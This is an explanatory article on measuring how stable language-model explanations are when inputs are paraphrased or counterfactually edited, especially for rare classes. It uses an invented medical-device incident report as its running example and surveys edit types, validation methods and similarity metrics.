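# Testing whether language model explanations stay stable when inputs are edited, especially for rare classes

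## What it means for an explanation to be stable

An explanation of a model's answer is stable to the degree that it stays the same when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning. The idea comes from explainable AI, the field that studies why machine-learning systems give the answers they do. Stability matters for language models because people act on the reasons these models give. Organisations use them to sort documents such as insurance claims, patient notes and complaints, and often ask for a reason with each label. If replacing a word with a synonym produces a different reason for the same label, a reader has little ground for acting on either reason.

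Testers measure stability by editing documents and comparing the explanations before and after. They also make edits that change the facts, to see whether the explanations change too. Both tests are harder for rare classes, which are labels that apply to few documents. An ordinary test set has only a handful of these documents, and their labels and explanations can already be fragile.

### One incident report

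Suppose a hospital group uses a language model to sort incident reports about medical devices. Each report gets one of four labels: "death", "serious injury", "malfunction" or "no device problem". The first three are event types that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses in its own database, as FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains. In this invented queue, 2% of the reports belong to the class "serious injury". Here is one of them:

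> The infusion pump delivered a day's dose of morphine in one hour. The patient stopped breathing. A nurse gave naloxone, and the patient recovered.

Naloxone is an antidote to morphine. The model correctly labels the report "serious injury", with a probability of 0.91. The federal rule in eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit* counts an outcome as a serious injury if it threatens life, leaves permanent impairment or damage, or requires intervention to prevent permanent impairment.

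Along with the label, the model writes, "The pump gave an overdose and the patient stopped breathing, which is life-threatening." This sentence is a **rationale**, a free-text explanation that a model gives for its answer. Some models write the rationale before the answer, as a chain of thought, and others write it afterwards. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking for a rationale may influence the prediction.

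The tester can also compute **token attributions**, which are scores for each word of the input that express how much the word contributed to the answer. Four of the scores for this report, all invented, look like this:

| Word removed | Probability of "serious injury" without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| breathing | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| naloxone | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| morphine | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| recovered | 0.93 | −0.02 |

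The method behind the table is leave-one-out. The tester deletes one word, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the original label falls:

$$\text{score}(w_i) = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x$ is the full report, $x_{-i}$ is the report without its $i$-th word, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the model gave the full report. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose this method in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) because it requires only the model's outputs. It takes one run per word plus one for the full text, so 25 runs for these 24 words. Two other common methods, LIME and SHAP, hide many words at a time. LIME fits a simple model to the results of random deletions, and SHAP averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

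Usage varies between papers. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "rationale" for SHAP scores, which are token attributions in the sense above. Its stability score also averages over all pairs of inputs with the same label, which is different from measuring stability under edits. A report about a morphine overdose and a report about a burn can both be labelled as serious injuries, but their explanations should not be expected to match.

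### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

A **meaning-preserving edit** changes the input but should not change the correct answer or the reasons for it. In the pump report, a tester might replace "the patient stopped breathing" with "the patient's breathing stopped", and "gave" with "administered". **Stability** is the degree to which the explanation stays the same under such edits. If the explanation is stable, the rationale will still cite the breathing, perhaps in other words, and "breathing" will keep the highest score. If "hour" gets the highest score instead, or the rationale now cites only the antidote, stability is low.

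*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) includes an example of such a jump. A classifier had labelled a patient's description of symptoms "peptic ulcers". Burger, Chen and Le replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The label stayed the same, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh in the LIME explanation. They had searched for the replacements that would do the most damage, so the example shows that a harmless edit can have this effect, but not how often ordinary edits do.

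A **counterfactual edit** adds, removes or reverses evidence, so that the answer or the reasons may have to change. The tester could replace everything after the first sentence of the pump report with "The pump was on a test bench, with no patient attached." This would make "malfunction" the correct label and the old rationale false. A smaller, more instructive edit changes "stopped breathing" to "grew drowsy but kept breathing" and leaves the naloxone in. A reviewer could still defend "serious injury" because the patient needed intervention, so the label may stay the same, but a rationale that cites stopped breathing would now be false. **Responsiveness** is the degree to which an explanation changes, in the right way, when a counterfactual edit changes what the model relies on.

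Here, a counterfactual edit is a change the tester makes to the input. The term is used differently in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), where the model proposes an edit meant to flip its own answer, and that proposed edit is the explanation.

Together, the definitions require an explanation to stay the same when the input's meaning does, and to change when the evidence the model uses changes. The first requirement is too easy to meet alone. A model that gave "This report describes a problem with a device" as its explanation for every report would be perfectly stable, and a stable explanation can also be false. Using both kinds of edit together is an established way to test answers, but is less established for explanations. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes ProbVAA, a set of statements from voting-advice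 questionnaires for which Ceron and colleagues (2024) wrote both paraphrases and reversals. They found that larger models were more robust to these changes than smaller ones, though still susceptible.

The second requirement applies only to edits that change something the model uses. Suppose another model gives the pump report the same label and rationale, but its label depends only on the word "naloxone". If the tester changes "stopped breathing" to "kept breathing", nothing this model relies on has changed, so an accurate explanation of its answer should stay the same. A tester who penalized the explanation for not changing would be grading it against a nurse's reasoning instead of the model's. The tester can avoid this by tracking the model's answer, or preferably its probability, as well as the explanation.

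### Where the requirements come from

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should receive similar explanations, and proposed a way to measure whether they do. Write $f(x)$ for the list of attribution scores that a method assigns to input $x$. Their measure searches all inputs $x'$ within a small distance of $x$ for the largest value of

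$$\frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

which is the change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. They worked with tabular data and images, not text. In one test they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the probability of the label "bull mastiff" moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307, and the explanation still came out very different.

Text cannot be edited in arbitrarily small steps. The smallest edit to a report changes one character or one word, and a single word can turn "stopped breathing" into "kept breathing". Testers therefore judge whether two versions mean the same thing, instead of measuring the numerical distance between them.

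The second requirement, that similar decisions should have similar explanations and dissimilar decisions dissimilar ones, appears in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Their larger aim was to separate two qualities that researchers had been conflating. **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer, and **plausibility** is how convincing it is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. The naloxone-only model's rationale about breathing is plausible, because it would satisfy any nurse, but unfaithful, because deleting the breathing sentence leaves the label unchanged while deleting "naloxone" flips it. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this combination possibly the worst case, and gave the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a reoffending prediction and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.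 They also concluded that faithfulness comes in degrees and that human ratings cannot measure it, since a rater who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

This argument assumes that a model treats inputs as similar when people do, and there is a serious objection to assuming that of language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that removing a comma can be enough to change a language model's output. If the model does react to the comma, a faithful explanation should change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't, and their answer depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model wants to see the comma's influence, while someone trying to learn about device injuries wants an explanation built on the evidence that matters consistently. I read the stability test as a test of the whole system,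 so it remains valid despite the objection, but a failure can come from either the model or the explanation.

### Four sources of variation

Explanations also differ for reasons other than edits to the case, but the vocabulary obscures this. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023) found in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* that researchers use "robustness", "sensitivity" and "stability" for overlapping concepts, including how explanations respond to changes in the input, the model and the settings of the explanation method.

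A stability test measures how editing the input changes an explanation, so everything else must stay the same. Zhang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, changed only the text of the case, and set the temperature to 0, which makes a language model choose the most likely next token every time.

Sampling the same model again can change its rationale even when the input is unedited, because at higher temperatures the model picks its words partly at random. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran one prompt eight times on the same scientific paper and compared the answers to 44 questions. Similarity averaged 0.664, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It reached 0.921 for factual questions such as the publication reference and was lower for open-ended questions, which requests for a rationale usually are.

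Attribution methods that draw random samples have the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tabular data, where a credit model refuses a loan with high confidence. One SHAP run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. The **noise floor** is the amount an explanation varies between runs on the same unedited input, and a change after an edit means little unless it exceeds that amount.

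Changing the prompt means rewording the model's instructions while leaving the input as it is. It is easy to confuse with editing the input because the model receives both as one text. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reworded only the instructions of a model that labelled tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. Across three rewordings, 84% to 89% of the labels stayed the same.

A model's explanation can change when only the style of the prompt changes. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether two database records described the same thing, and had each model score the features behind its answer. They used a bare request, a prompt with worked examples, and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then compared the feature rankings across prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical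 orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Temperature was 0 and results barely varied between repeated runs, so resampling accounts for little of the disagreement. The models reported these scores themselves, however, and the scores were not computed by leave-one-out.

Framing can have a similar effect outside classification. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated their situation as less aversive after a tool call that changed only the framing. Claude Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55.

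**Retraining** a model may change the reasons for its answers even when the answers stay the same. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a small language model for each task, varying only the random seed. They kept copies of equivalent accuracy and compared token attributions on texts that all of them labelled alike. When the task was to tell sentences with "John" from sentences with "James", the attributions agreed almost perfectly across copies. When a random word replaced "James", leaving the second class without its own marker, the correlation for that class dropped to around 0.7. In the device queue, "malfunction" is partly a class of this kind, because the absence of words about harm distinguishes it from "serious injury".

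### Three meanings of "rare"

A **rare class** is a label that applies to few cases in the training data, the test set or actual use. A class can be rare in one of these but not in the others.

How rare a class is in the training data affects what the model had a chance to learn about it. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) groups 1,154 labels for real FDA device reports by this kind of rarity. Labels on more than 1% of the training reports are "head" labels, so a 2% class would count as common, and those on fewer than 0.01% are "extreme tail". This rarity is hard to establish for a general-purpose language model that works from a prompt, because the user seldom knows how many similar reports were in the training text.

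A tester can learn less about a class that is rare in the test set. A random sample of 500 reports from the hospital queue, for example, would contain about ten serious injuries. The tester can fix this by deliberately collecting 250 serious-injury reports, so that the class is no longer rare in the test, although it is still just as rare in the queue.

How rare a class is in actual use depends on its **base rate**, the share of all cases that belong to it, which varies greatly with where the cases come from. Physician's Weekly (2025) reports that a study of manufacturers' initial reports to the FDA counted 13,587 deaths, 1,552,268 injuries and 2,866,693 others. Injuries were about 35% of the total, far more than the 2% in the example. The FDA's reports are already filtered, because manufacturers are required to report only deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to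 cause either if they happened again, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. A hospital's internal queue also includes less serious problems, such as flat batteries and broken clips. Even a dataset drawn from the FDA's reports may have different proportions. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, kept every death and a high share of the rarer labels when they reduced the size of their dataset.

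A rare class differs from a demographic minority because it is defined by patients' outcomes, and every demographic group has patients in every class. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations between groups defined by attributes such as gender and found disparities in quality, more often when the model was complex. A comparison between groups can find no disparity even when explanations for serious injuries are unstable, because 98% of the reports behind the averages belong to other classes.

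## Making the edited inputs and checking them

If an automatic paraphrase of the pump report leaves out the sentence about breathing, the explanation should change. A tester who counts that change as instability will mistake a fault in the edit for a fault in the model. Software can produce thousands of edits in minutes, so most of the work is choosing the right kinds of edits and checking the results.

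### Ten edits of one report

The edits below are ordered roughly from light to heavy. The first seven are meant to preserve the meaning, though deletion often changes it, and the last three are counterfactual.

| Edit | Part of the pump report after the edit | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "The pateint stopped braething." | Same | Same; the misspelt word keeps its high score |
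| Synonym replacement | "A nurse administered naloxone" | Same | Same |
| Word deletion | "The patient breathing." | Depends on the lost word | Depends on the lost word |
| Word shuffling | "The stopped patient breathing." | Same, if a reader can still recover the meaning | Same, on that condition |
| Back-translation | "The patient was no longer breathing." | Same | Same reasons, perhaps in other words |
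| Paraphrase | "Within an hour the pump had given a full day's morphine, and the patient's breathing stopped." | Same | Same reasons, perhaps in other words |
| Neutral wrapper | "Text of the report: … End of report." | Same | Same, with scores near zero for the wrapper's words |
| Negating a finding | "The patient did not stop breathing." | May stay, because the patient still received naloxone | Can no longer cite stopped breathing |
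| Removing a finding | No sentence about breathing | May stay, for the same reason | Can no longer cite stopped breathing |
| Replacing a finding | "A nurse gave naloxone, but the patient died." | "Death" | Must cite the death |

Typing errors can affect a language model more than a human reader because the model reads text in chunks called tokens, and a misspelling breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar ones. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited the questions of six multiple-choice tests. Word-level edits such as typing errors and stray spaces cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by up to 6.5 points on average, and paraphrases cut it by up to 0.4. For GPT-5, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect it may have standardised the wording and made the questions easier. A tester who uses only machine-written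 paraphrases could therefore overestimate how stable a model will be on reports typed by hurried nurses.

Averages can also hide the effect of an edit. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalogue of 68 edits in 11 families, describes swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there". Around fifty answers changed on each model, but accuracy barely moved because some answers became right while others became wrong. The tester therefore needs to compare each report with its own edited version.

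Synonyms are riskier in technical text. *AgentRobustBench* gives the example of "standard deviation" rewritten as "variance measure", which is a different quantity. In the pump report, "was short of breath" would be a poor substitute for "stopped breathing". Tran had a language model judge whether edited texts kept their meaning. Formatting changes passed every time and word-level edits passed 74% of the time, though the test used only six texts.

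Random deletion is worse because its effect depends on which word is deleted. Zhang and colleagues edited 5%, 10% or 20% of the words or characters, which would mean deleting one, two or four words from the 24-word pump report. Deleting "the" does no harm, but deleting "stopped" reverses the key finding. Tran's catalogue has a safer version that deletes only common function words and keeps negations.

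Zhang and colleagues measured how often each edit changed the word with the highest attribution:

| Edit | BERT and RoBERTa, small models that classify text | Four larger language models |
|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 83% | 20% |
| Word shuffling | 69% | 22% |
| Synonyms and back-translation | about 3% | about 2% |

Some of the gap between the rows may come from the formula, which compares the position of the top word instead of the word itself. Deleting "infusion" moves "breathing" from the sixteenth position to the fifteenth, and the formula as written counts that as a change. The rate for back-translation is surprisingly low, since translating a text into German and back should often move or replace the top word. Perhaps most texts came back nearly unchanged. Tran notes that a more distant language produces more drift, so testers can partly control the strength of the edit by choosing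 the language.

A counterfactual edit must be consistent across the whole report. *iFlip* (2026) found that older automatic editors often changed only some mentions of a person or thing, so the model's answer did not flip. The negated pump report has this weakness, because in it the patient never stopped breathing but still recovered. A faithfulness test that inserts a random word and checks whether the explanation mentions it does not require rewriting the rest of the report.

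### Broken text and fluent replacements

A sentence like "The stopped patient breathing" would not appear in a real report, so a test with such sentences measures how a model handles damaged text. That is useful if a scanner or dictation program drops words, but it is weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary reports.

Explanation methods such as leave-one-out and LIME can also produce broken text, because they delete words. When leave-one-out removes "breathing" from the pump report, the model's input becomes "The patient stopped." The fall in probability then reflects both the missing evidence and the odd sentence. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" shrinking to "movie bad", to which a classifier trained on natural text may respond unreliably.

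Their method replaces the hidden words instead of deleting them. It picks which words to hide, and a language model fills the gaps without changing the other words. Half of the new texts use neutral fillings, which should preserve the label, and half use fillings that should push the classifier towards another label. In the pump report, "stopped responding" would be a neutral filling for "stopped breathing", and "stopped fidgeting" would push the classifier towards "malfunction". After generating 20 such texts, the method fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does, and takes the scores from that model's weights.

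Mihaila and colleagues compared the scores with words that human annotators had marked as important. They used ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.255 | 0.598 |

The improvement is large, but it was measured on only 150 short texts with BERT classifiers, and agreement with human markings is better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful. Fluent replacements also add new evidence to the text. For example, "stopped responding" is itself a sign of serious injury, so the score for "breathing" depends partly on what the language model wrote in its place.

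### Checking each edit

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples of each edit type on each test. Three experts also labelled 35 examples of each of the riskiest types, such as typing errors and merged words. The needed information was kept in 99.8% of the judged cases.

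This standard suits a test of answers but is too lenient for a test of explanations, where the check has to cover the reasons as well as the label. For example, a paraphrase of the pump report could omit the detail about breathing but keep the naloxone. The edit could pass because "Serious injury" would still be defensible, even though the evidence for the original rationale would be gone.

Human reviewers can apply a stricter rule. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) includes instructions for native speakers who compared sentences with their paraphrases. They had to reject any paraphrase that flipped a negation, changed a number, left out a named person or place, changed how certain a claim was, or altered the claim through any other omission or weakening. Under these rules, "may have stopped breathing" fails when the original is certain, and "a large dose" fails as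 a paraphrase of "a day's dose".

An **entailment test** automates part of this by checking whether one text must be true if another is. If the edited report entails the original, no fact has gone missing, but the edit may have added one. For example, "The patient stopped breathing and had a stroke" still entails "The patient stopped breathing." To catch additions, the tester also has to check whether the original entails the edited report.

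In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) required most kinds of rewritten maths problems to entail the originals. The answer-preserving edits also had to keep the original numbers, and a language model judged the candidates. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed every check that applied to them, and the rest, about a fifth, were discarded.

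The number of edits rejected depends on which model judges them. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 rejected 2.4% of 250 paraphrases and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 8.0% of the same set. *SPARTA* (2025) describes language models approving paraphrases so abstract that they read like riddles. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the edits a model has approved.

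Counterfactual edits can change too little to reverse the correct label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label texts that language models had edited for this purpose. For film reviews, the edits succeeded only 42% to 73% of the time, depending on the editing method and model. Automatic judges did not reliably detect the failures. Even the best judge's estimate of the success rate differed from the rate based on human labels by about 23 percentage points on average. The judges that came closest to the human labels were from a different model family than the editor and had no extra training on the task. Wang and colleagues concluded that people still need to check the edits.

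### Severity ladders

A yes-or-no check does not show how demanding an accepted edit is. Golsefid graded edits on five levels, placing most of them by the share of the text that had changed. An edit generated for level 3 but measured at level 2 counted as level 2. The levels show where each model starts to fail, which Golsefid defines as the first level where accuracy drops below 80% of its value on unedited problems. None of the four models failed by this definition under paraphrase, but the smallest, phi4-mini, failed at level 2 under typing errors and similar noise.

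The share of changed text is a sensible way to measure the size of edits that have already passed a meaning check, but it can be badly misleading for counterfactual edits. Replacing "stopped" with "kept" changes about 3% of the pump report, far less than a harmless paraphrase of the whole report would.

### Rating how much an edit should matter

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate an edit by how far it disrupts the reasoning behind the original answer and shifts support to another. Their scale has four levels, shown here with examples from the pump report:

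| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The meaning stays the same, or the change does not affect the reasoning | "The patient's breathing stopped." |
| 1 | A small change that leaves the answer supported | "in two hours" for "in one hour" |
| 2 | The answer loses much or all of its support, but no other option clearly gains it | "kept breathing" for "stopped breathing" |
| 3 | Support clearly moves to another available answer | The pump was on a test bench with no patient |

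They applied the scale to input edits, which change the question, and to chain-of-thought edits, which change the model's written reasoning. After a chain-of-thought edit, the model answers with the altered reasoning in its context. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets, and the models were small, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters.

To test automatic ratings, one annotator rated 96 input edits and 96 chain-of-thought edits by hand. A second annotator rated 18 of each. The two mostly agreed, but for chain-of-thought edits they often differed over whether the strength was 1, 2 or 3. Le and colleagues then compared three automatic measures with the first annotator's ratings, using the 80 edits of each kind that remained after they had set some aside as examples for the judge:

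| Measure | Correlation, input edits | Correlation, chain-of-thought edits |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge with the scale and examples | 0.885 | 0.888 |
| Embedding distance | −0.096 | −0.056 |
| Change in surprisal | 0.066 | −0.283 |

Embedding distance compares numerical summaries of what two texts mean. Surprisal measures how improbable a text's words are under a language model. Neither measure takes the question into account. For example, one question was about what happens to bacon left too long on a hot stove, and an edit to the reasoning changed bacon from a meat to a vegetable. This edit changes the meaning a lot but doesn't affect whether the bacon burns. Surprisal did worst on chain-of-thought edits, probably because a full paraphrase changes words in every step even though its edit strength is 0.

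Tran found a correlation of 0.57 between embedding similarity and a judge's verdicts, but the judge had the easier task of deciding whether two texts meant the same thing. Embeddings may therefore help filter paraphrases, but they are a poor guide to whether a change should affect the answer.

Le and colleagues used their judge to rate an existing collection of chain-of-thought edits, made by Tutek and colleagues (2025). More than half of the edits had a strength of 0 or 1, and for most models, fewer than 10% had a strength of 3. Tutek and colleagues had used the edits to test whether models changed their answers. If a model kept its answer, the answer could seem not to depend on the model's reasoning, when in fact the edit was too weak to justify a different one.

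### Answer flip rates by strength

Once every edit has a rating, the tester can compute the answer flip rate separately for each strength $s$:

$$FR(s) = \frac{\text{edits of strength } s \text{ that change the answer}}{\text{all edits of strength } s}$$

FR(0) should be low and FR(3) high. Le and colleagues found that FR(0) was often above 20% for input edits but close to zero for chain-of-thought edits.

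The 20% reflects more than sensitivity to wording. The input edits were generated with a prompt for a question containing at least one mistake, so some edits of strength 0 are harmless changes of fact. One question compared the mass of a litre of feathers with that of a litre of iron nails. The edit changed the nails to two litres, which are still heavier, but the model switched its answer to the feathers. That looks more like poor reasoning than a reaction to phrasing.

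Le and colleagues' overall score is FR(3) − FR(0), which rewards a model for changing its answer only when it should. Llama-3-8B scored 68.5 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when the inputs were edited. Its FR(3) was about 84%, so its FR(0) was about 15%. The same model scored 24.7 on the same questions when its chain of thought was edited instead. Le and colleagues therefore advise comparing models only under the same kind of edit.

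The results should include both rates, because the subtraction also loses information. A model with an FR(3) of 90% and an FR(0) of 40% scores 50 points, the same as one with 50% and 0%. In the device queue, the first model would relabel 40% of reports after a harmless edit, while the second would miss half of the decisive changes.

FR(3) − FR(0) scores only the answers, so it misses changes in the rationales. If a harmless edit leaves the answer as "serious injury" but moves the rationale from the breathing to the size of the dose, FR(0) does not change. If the test-bench edit produces "malfunction" with a rationale about a patient who stopped breathing, FR(3) counts it as a success. A switch to "death" would also count, since any change of answer does. A tester can still use the strength ratings for explanations by grouping measurements of explanation change by the same four levels.

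### When the choice of edit reverses a ranking

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) compared paraphrases with template wrappers, which put neutral text around a passage without changing its words. Four models labelled each rule according to whether a fixed computer check could settle it or it needed judgement. A flip meant that a model gave different labels to versions of the same rule. The study tested borderline rules, on which the models had disagreed, and used clear rules, on which they had all agreed, as a control.

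| Model | Paraphrase: borderline / clear | Template: borderline / clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% / 8% | 44% / 7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 16% / 10% | 20% / 27% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% / 8% | 13% / 10% |
| Claude Opus | 28% / 6% | 33% / 5% |

GPT-4o was the most stable model on borderline rules under paraphrase and the least stable under templates. According to Rhodes, it had looked stable because it answered "judgement" almost every time, and the templates disrupted that pattern. Sonnet moved from third to first. The paraphrase test used 134 borderline rules and the template test used 172, which could explain small differences but hardly a jump from 15% to 44%.

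The experiment measured labels, but the same problem could easily affect explanations. Templates cannot lose a fact because no language model writes them, while paraphrases are closer to how reports differ in practice. A tester should use both and report their results separately, since an average would hide the reversal.

### Checking edits by class

Paraphrasing can be especially harmful for rare classes. A paraphraser might turn the pump report into "The pump gave too much morphine. Staff treated the patient, who recovered." This is fluent and true, but it omits the detail that made the injury life-threatening. Simplifying a report about a flat battery in the same way would probably lose nothing important.

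The evidence for this hazard is indirect. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), rewriting by language models pushed classifiers that predict writers' traits towards one dominant class, such as "older" for writers of every age. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that classifiers of writers' native language recognised as little as 11% of the British English texts after rewriting. In a similar task in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), GPT-4o often fell back on "Spanish" and Qwen3.6-Plus on "Chinese" when paraphrasing had removed the clues. These classes depend on style, which a paraphrase is supposed to change, so the loss may be smaller for classes that depend on facts. If the loss does occur in the device queue, the likely fallback is a common label such as "malfunction".

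A paraphraser may also refuse to rewrite some texts. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model refused only 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit content. But refusals can be concentrated in certain kinds of text. Mihaila and colleagues tried an older explanation method that relies on free paraphrasing, and it failed on 86% of hate-speech texts and none of the film reviews. They suspect that safety filters caused the failures. Reports of overdoses or self-harm could plausibly trigger the same filters.

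An overall pass rate will not reveal either problem. Suppose a tester paraphrases 1,000 reports, of which 20 are serious injuries, and the paraphraser spoils 8 of those 20 and 2 of the other 980. The overall pass rate is 99%, but the rate for serious injuries is 60%. A random audit could easily miss this. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) audited 50 pairs for each type of edit, and a random sample of 50 from these reports would contain one serious injury on average. The tester should instead have someone check every edited serious-injury report against a list of the facts that justify its label.

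Discarding the 8 spoiled edits may make the class look more stable than it is, because the 12 that remain are probably the plainest cases. The reviewers in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* avoided this by rewriting each failed paraphrase themselves and marking the corrected versions, so they discarded nothing. This is practical for a rare class because there are few reports to correct. Similar reports from real data can supplement the edits.

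## Measuring how much an explanation changes

Once the edits have passed their checks, the tester has two explanations for each report, one for the original text and one for the edited text. The tester then chooses how to measure the difference between them. This choice matters because one common measure can rate a pair of explanations as nearly identical while another rates the same pair as almost entirely different.

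### Comparing two lists of words

Suppose a tester paraphrases the start of the pump report as "Within an hour the pump had given a full day's morphine, and the patient's breathing stopped", and keeps the sentence about naloxone. The label is still "serious injury". The highest leave-one-out scores, all invented, are:

| Word | Original score (rank) | Score after paraphrase (rank) |
|---|---|---|
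| breathing | 0.39 (1) | 0.29 (2) |
| naloxone | 0.21 (2) | 0.30 (1) |
| stopped | 0.15 (3) | 0.14 (3) |
| morphine | 0.08 (4) | 0.09 (4) |
| dose | 0.05 (5) | not in the text |
| hour | 0.03 (6) | 0.04 (5) |

The **top-word flip rate** is the share of edited inputs on which the highest-scoring word changes. This paraphrase counts as a flip because "naloxone" now leads "breathing" by 0.01.

**Top-k Jaccard overlap** ignores order and compares only which words are in the top $k$. It divides the number of words on both lists by the number on either. The two top-five lists share four words and contain six between them:

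$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{4}{6} = 0.67$$

A **rank correlation** compares the order of the words that both lists contain. Spearman's version uses $d_i$, the difference between a word's two ranks, for each of the $n$ shared words:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

Kendall's tau instead compares the order of each pair of words. Five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both correlations leave out "dose" and "hour" because each appears in only one list.

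**Rank-biased overlap** (RBO) compares the top word, then the top two, then the top three, and gives the early comparisons more weight. If $A_d$ is the share of words that the lists have in common down to depth $d$, then for lists of length $k$

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}A_d + p^{\,k}A_k$$

The tester chooses a value of $p$ between 0 and 1. At $p = 0.5$, the top word gets half the weight, and the example scores 0.49. At $p = 0.9$, more of the weight goes to words further down the list, and the example scores 0.77.

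**Cosine similarity** uses the scores rather than their ranks. It treats each column as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two. With "dose" counted as zero in the second column, it comes to 0.95. A tester could therefore correctly describe this explanation as almost unchanged or as having a new main reason.

### Why the measures disagree

Burger, Chen and Le wrote that a measure for comparing explanations of text should give the top positions more weight, account for the sizes of the scores, handle words that are on only one list, and handle lists of different lengths. Jaccard overlap does not give the top positions more weight, and rank correlation does not account for the sizes of the scores. They chose rank-biased overlap (RBO) as the only common measure that meets all four criteria, although its weights depend on a word's rank and not on the score the explanation gave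 it.

Close scores cause much of the disagreement, because a tiny change can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues found this in tabular data when they repeated SHAP on the same loan applicants. They compared the differences between runs against baselines from randomly generated explanations. The distance between the score vectors almost never exceeded its baseline. But for one neural network, the top three features differed by more than their baseline in 49% of comparisons, and the leading feature changed in 42.9%. A tester who reports top-word flips should also report the gap between the first and second scores, because a flip across a gap of 0.01 means much less than one across a gap of 0.18.

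Different measures can give very different similarity scores for the same pair of explanations. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of heartburn. "Heartburn" remained the top word in the LIME explanation. The similarity between the two explanations was 0.90 on a weighted Jaccard measure, 0.72 on the unweighted version, 0.50 on a measure based on Spearman's footrule (which adds up how far each word has moved in the ranking), and 0.10 on what they call Kendall's tau.

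They then ran searches for word replacements that would lower the similarity to a set threshold, with each measure guiding its own search. Afterwards they rescored the successful cases with a synonym weighting, which counts "vomit" and "puked" as a partial match instead of two unrelated words. These are the success rates for symptom descriptions at a threshold of 50%:

| Measure | Successful searches | Still successful with synonym weighting |
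|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 8% | 0% |

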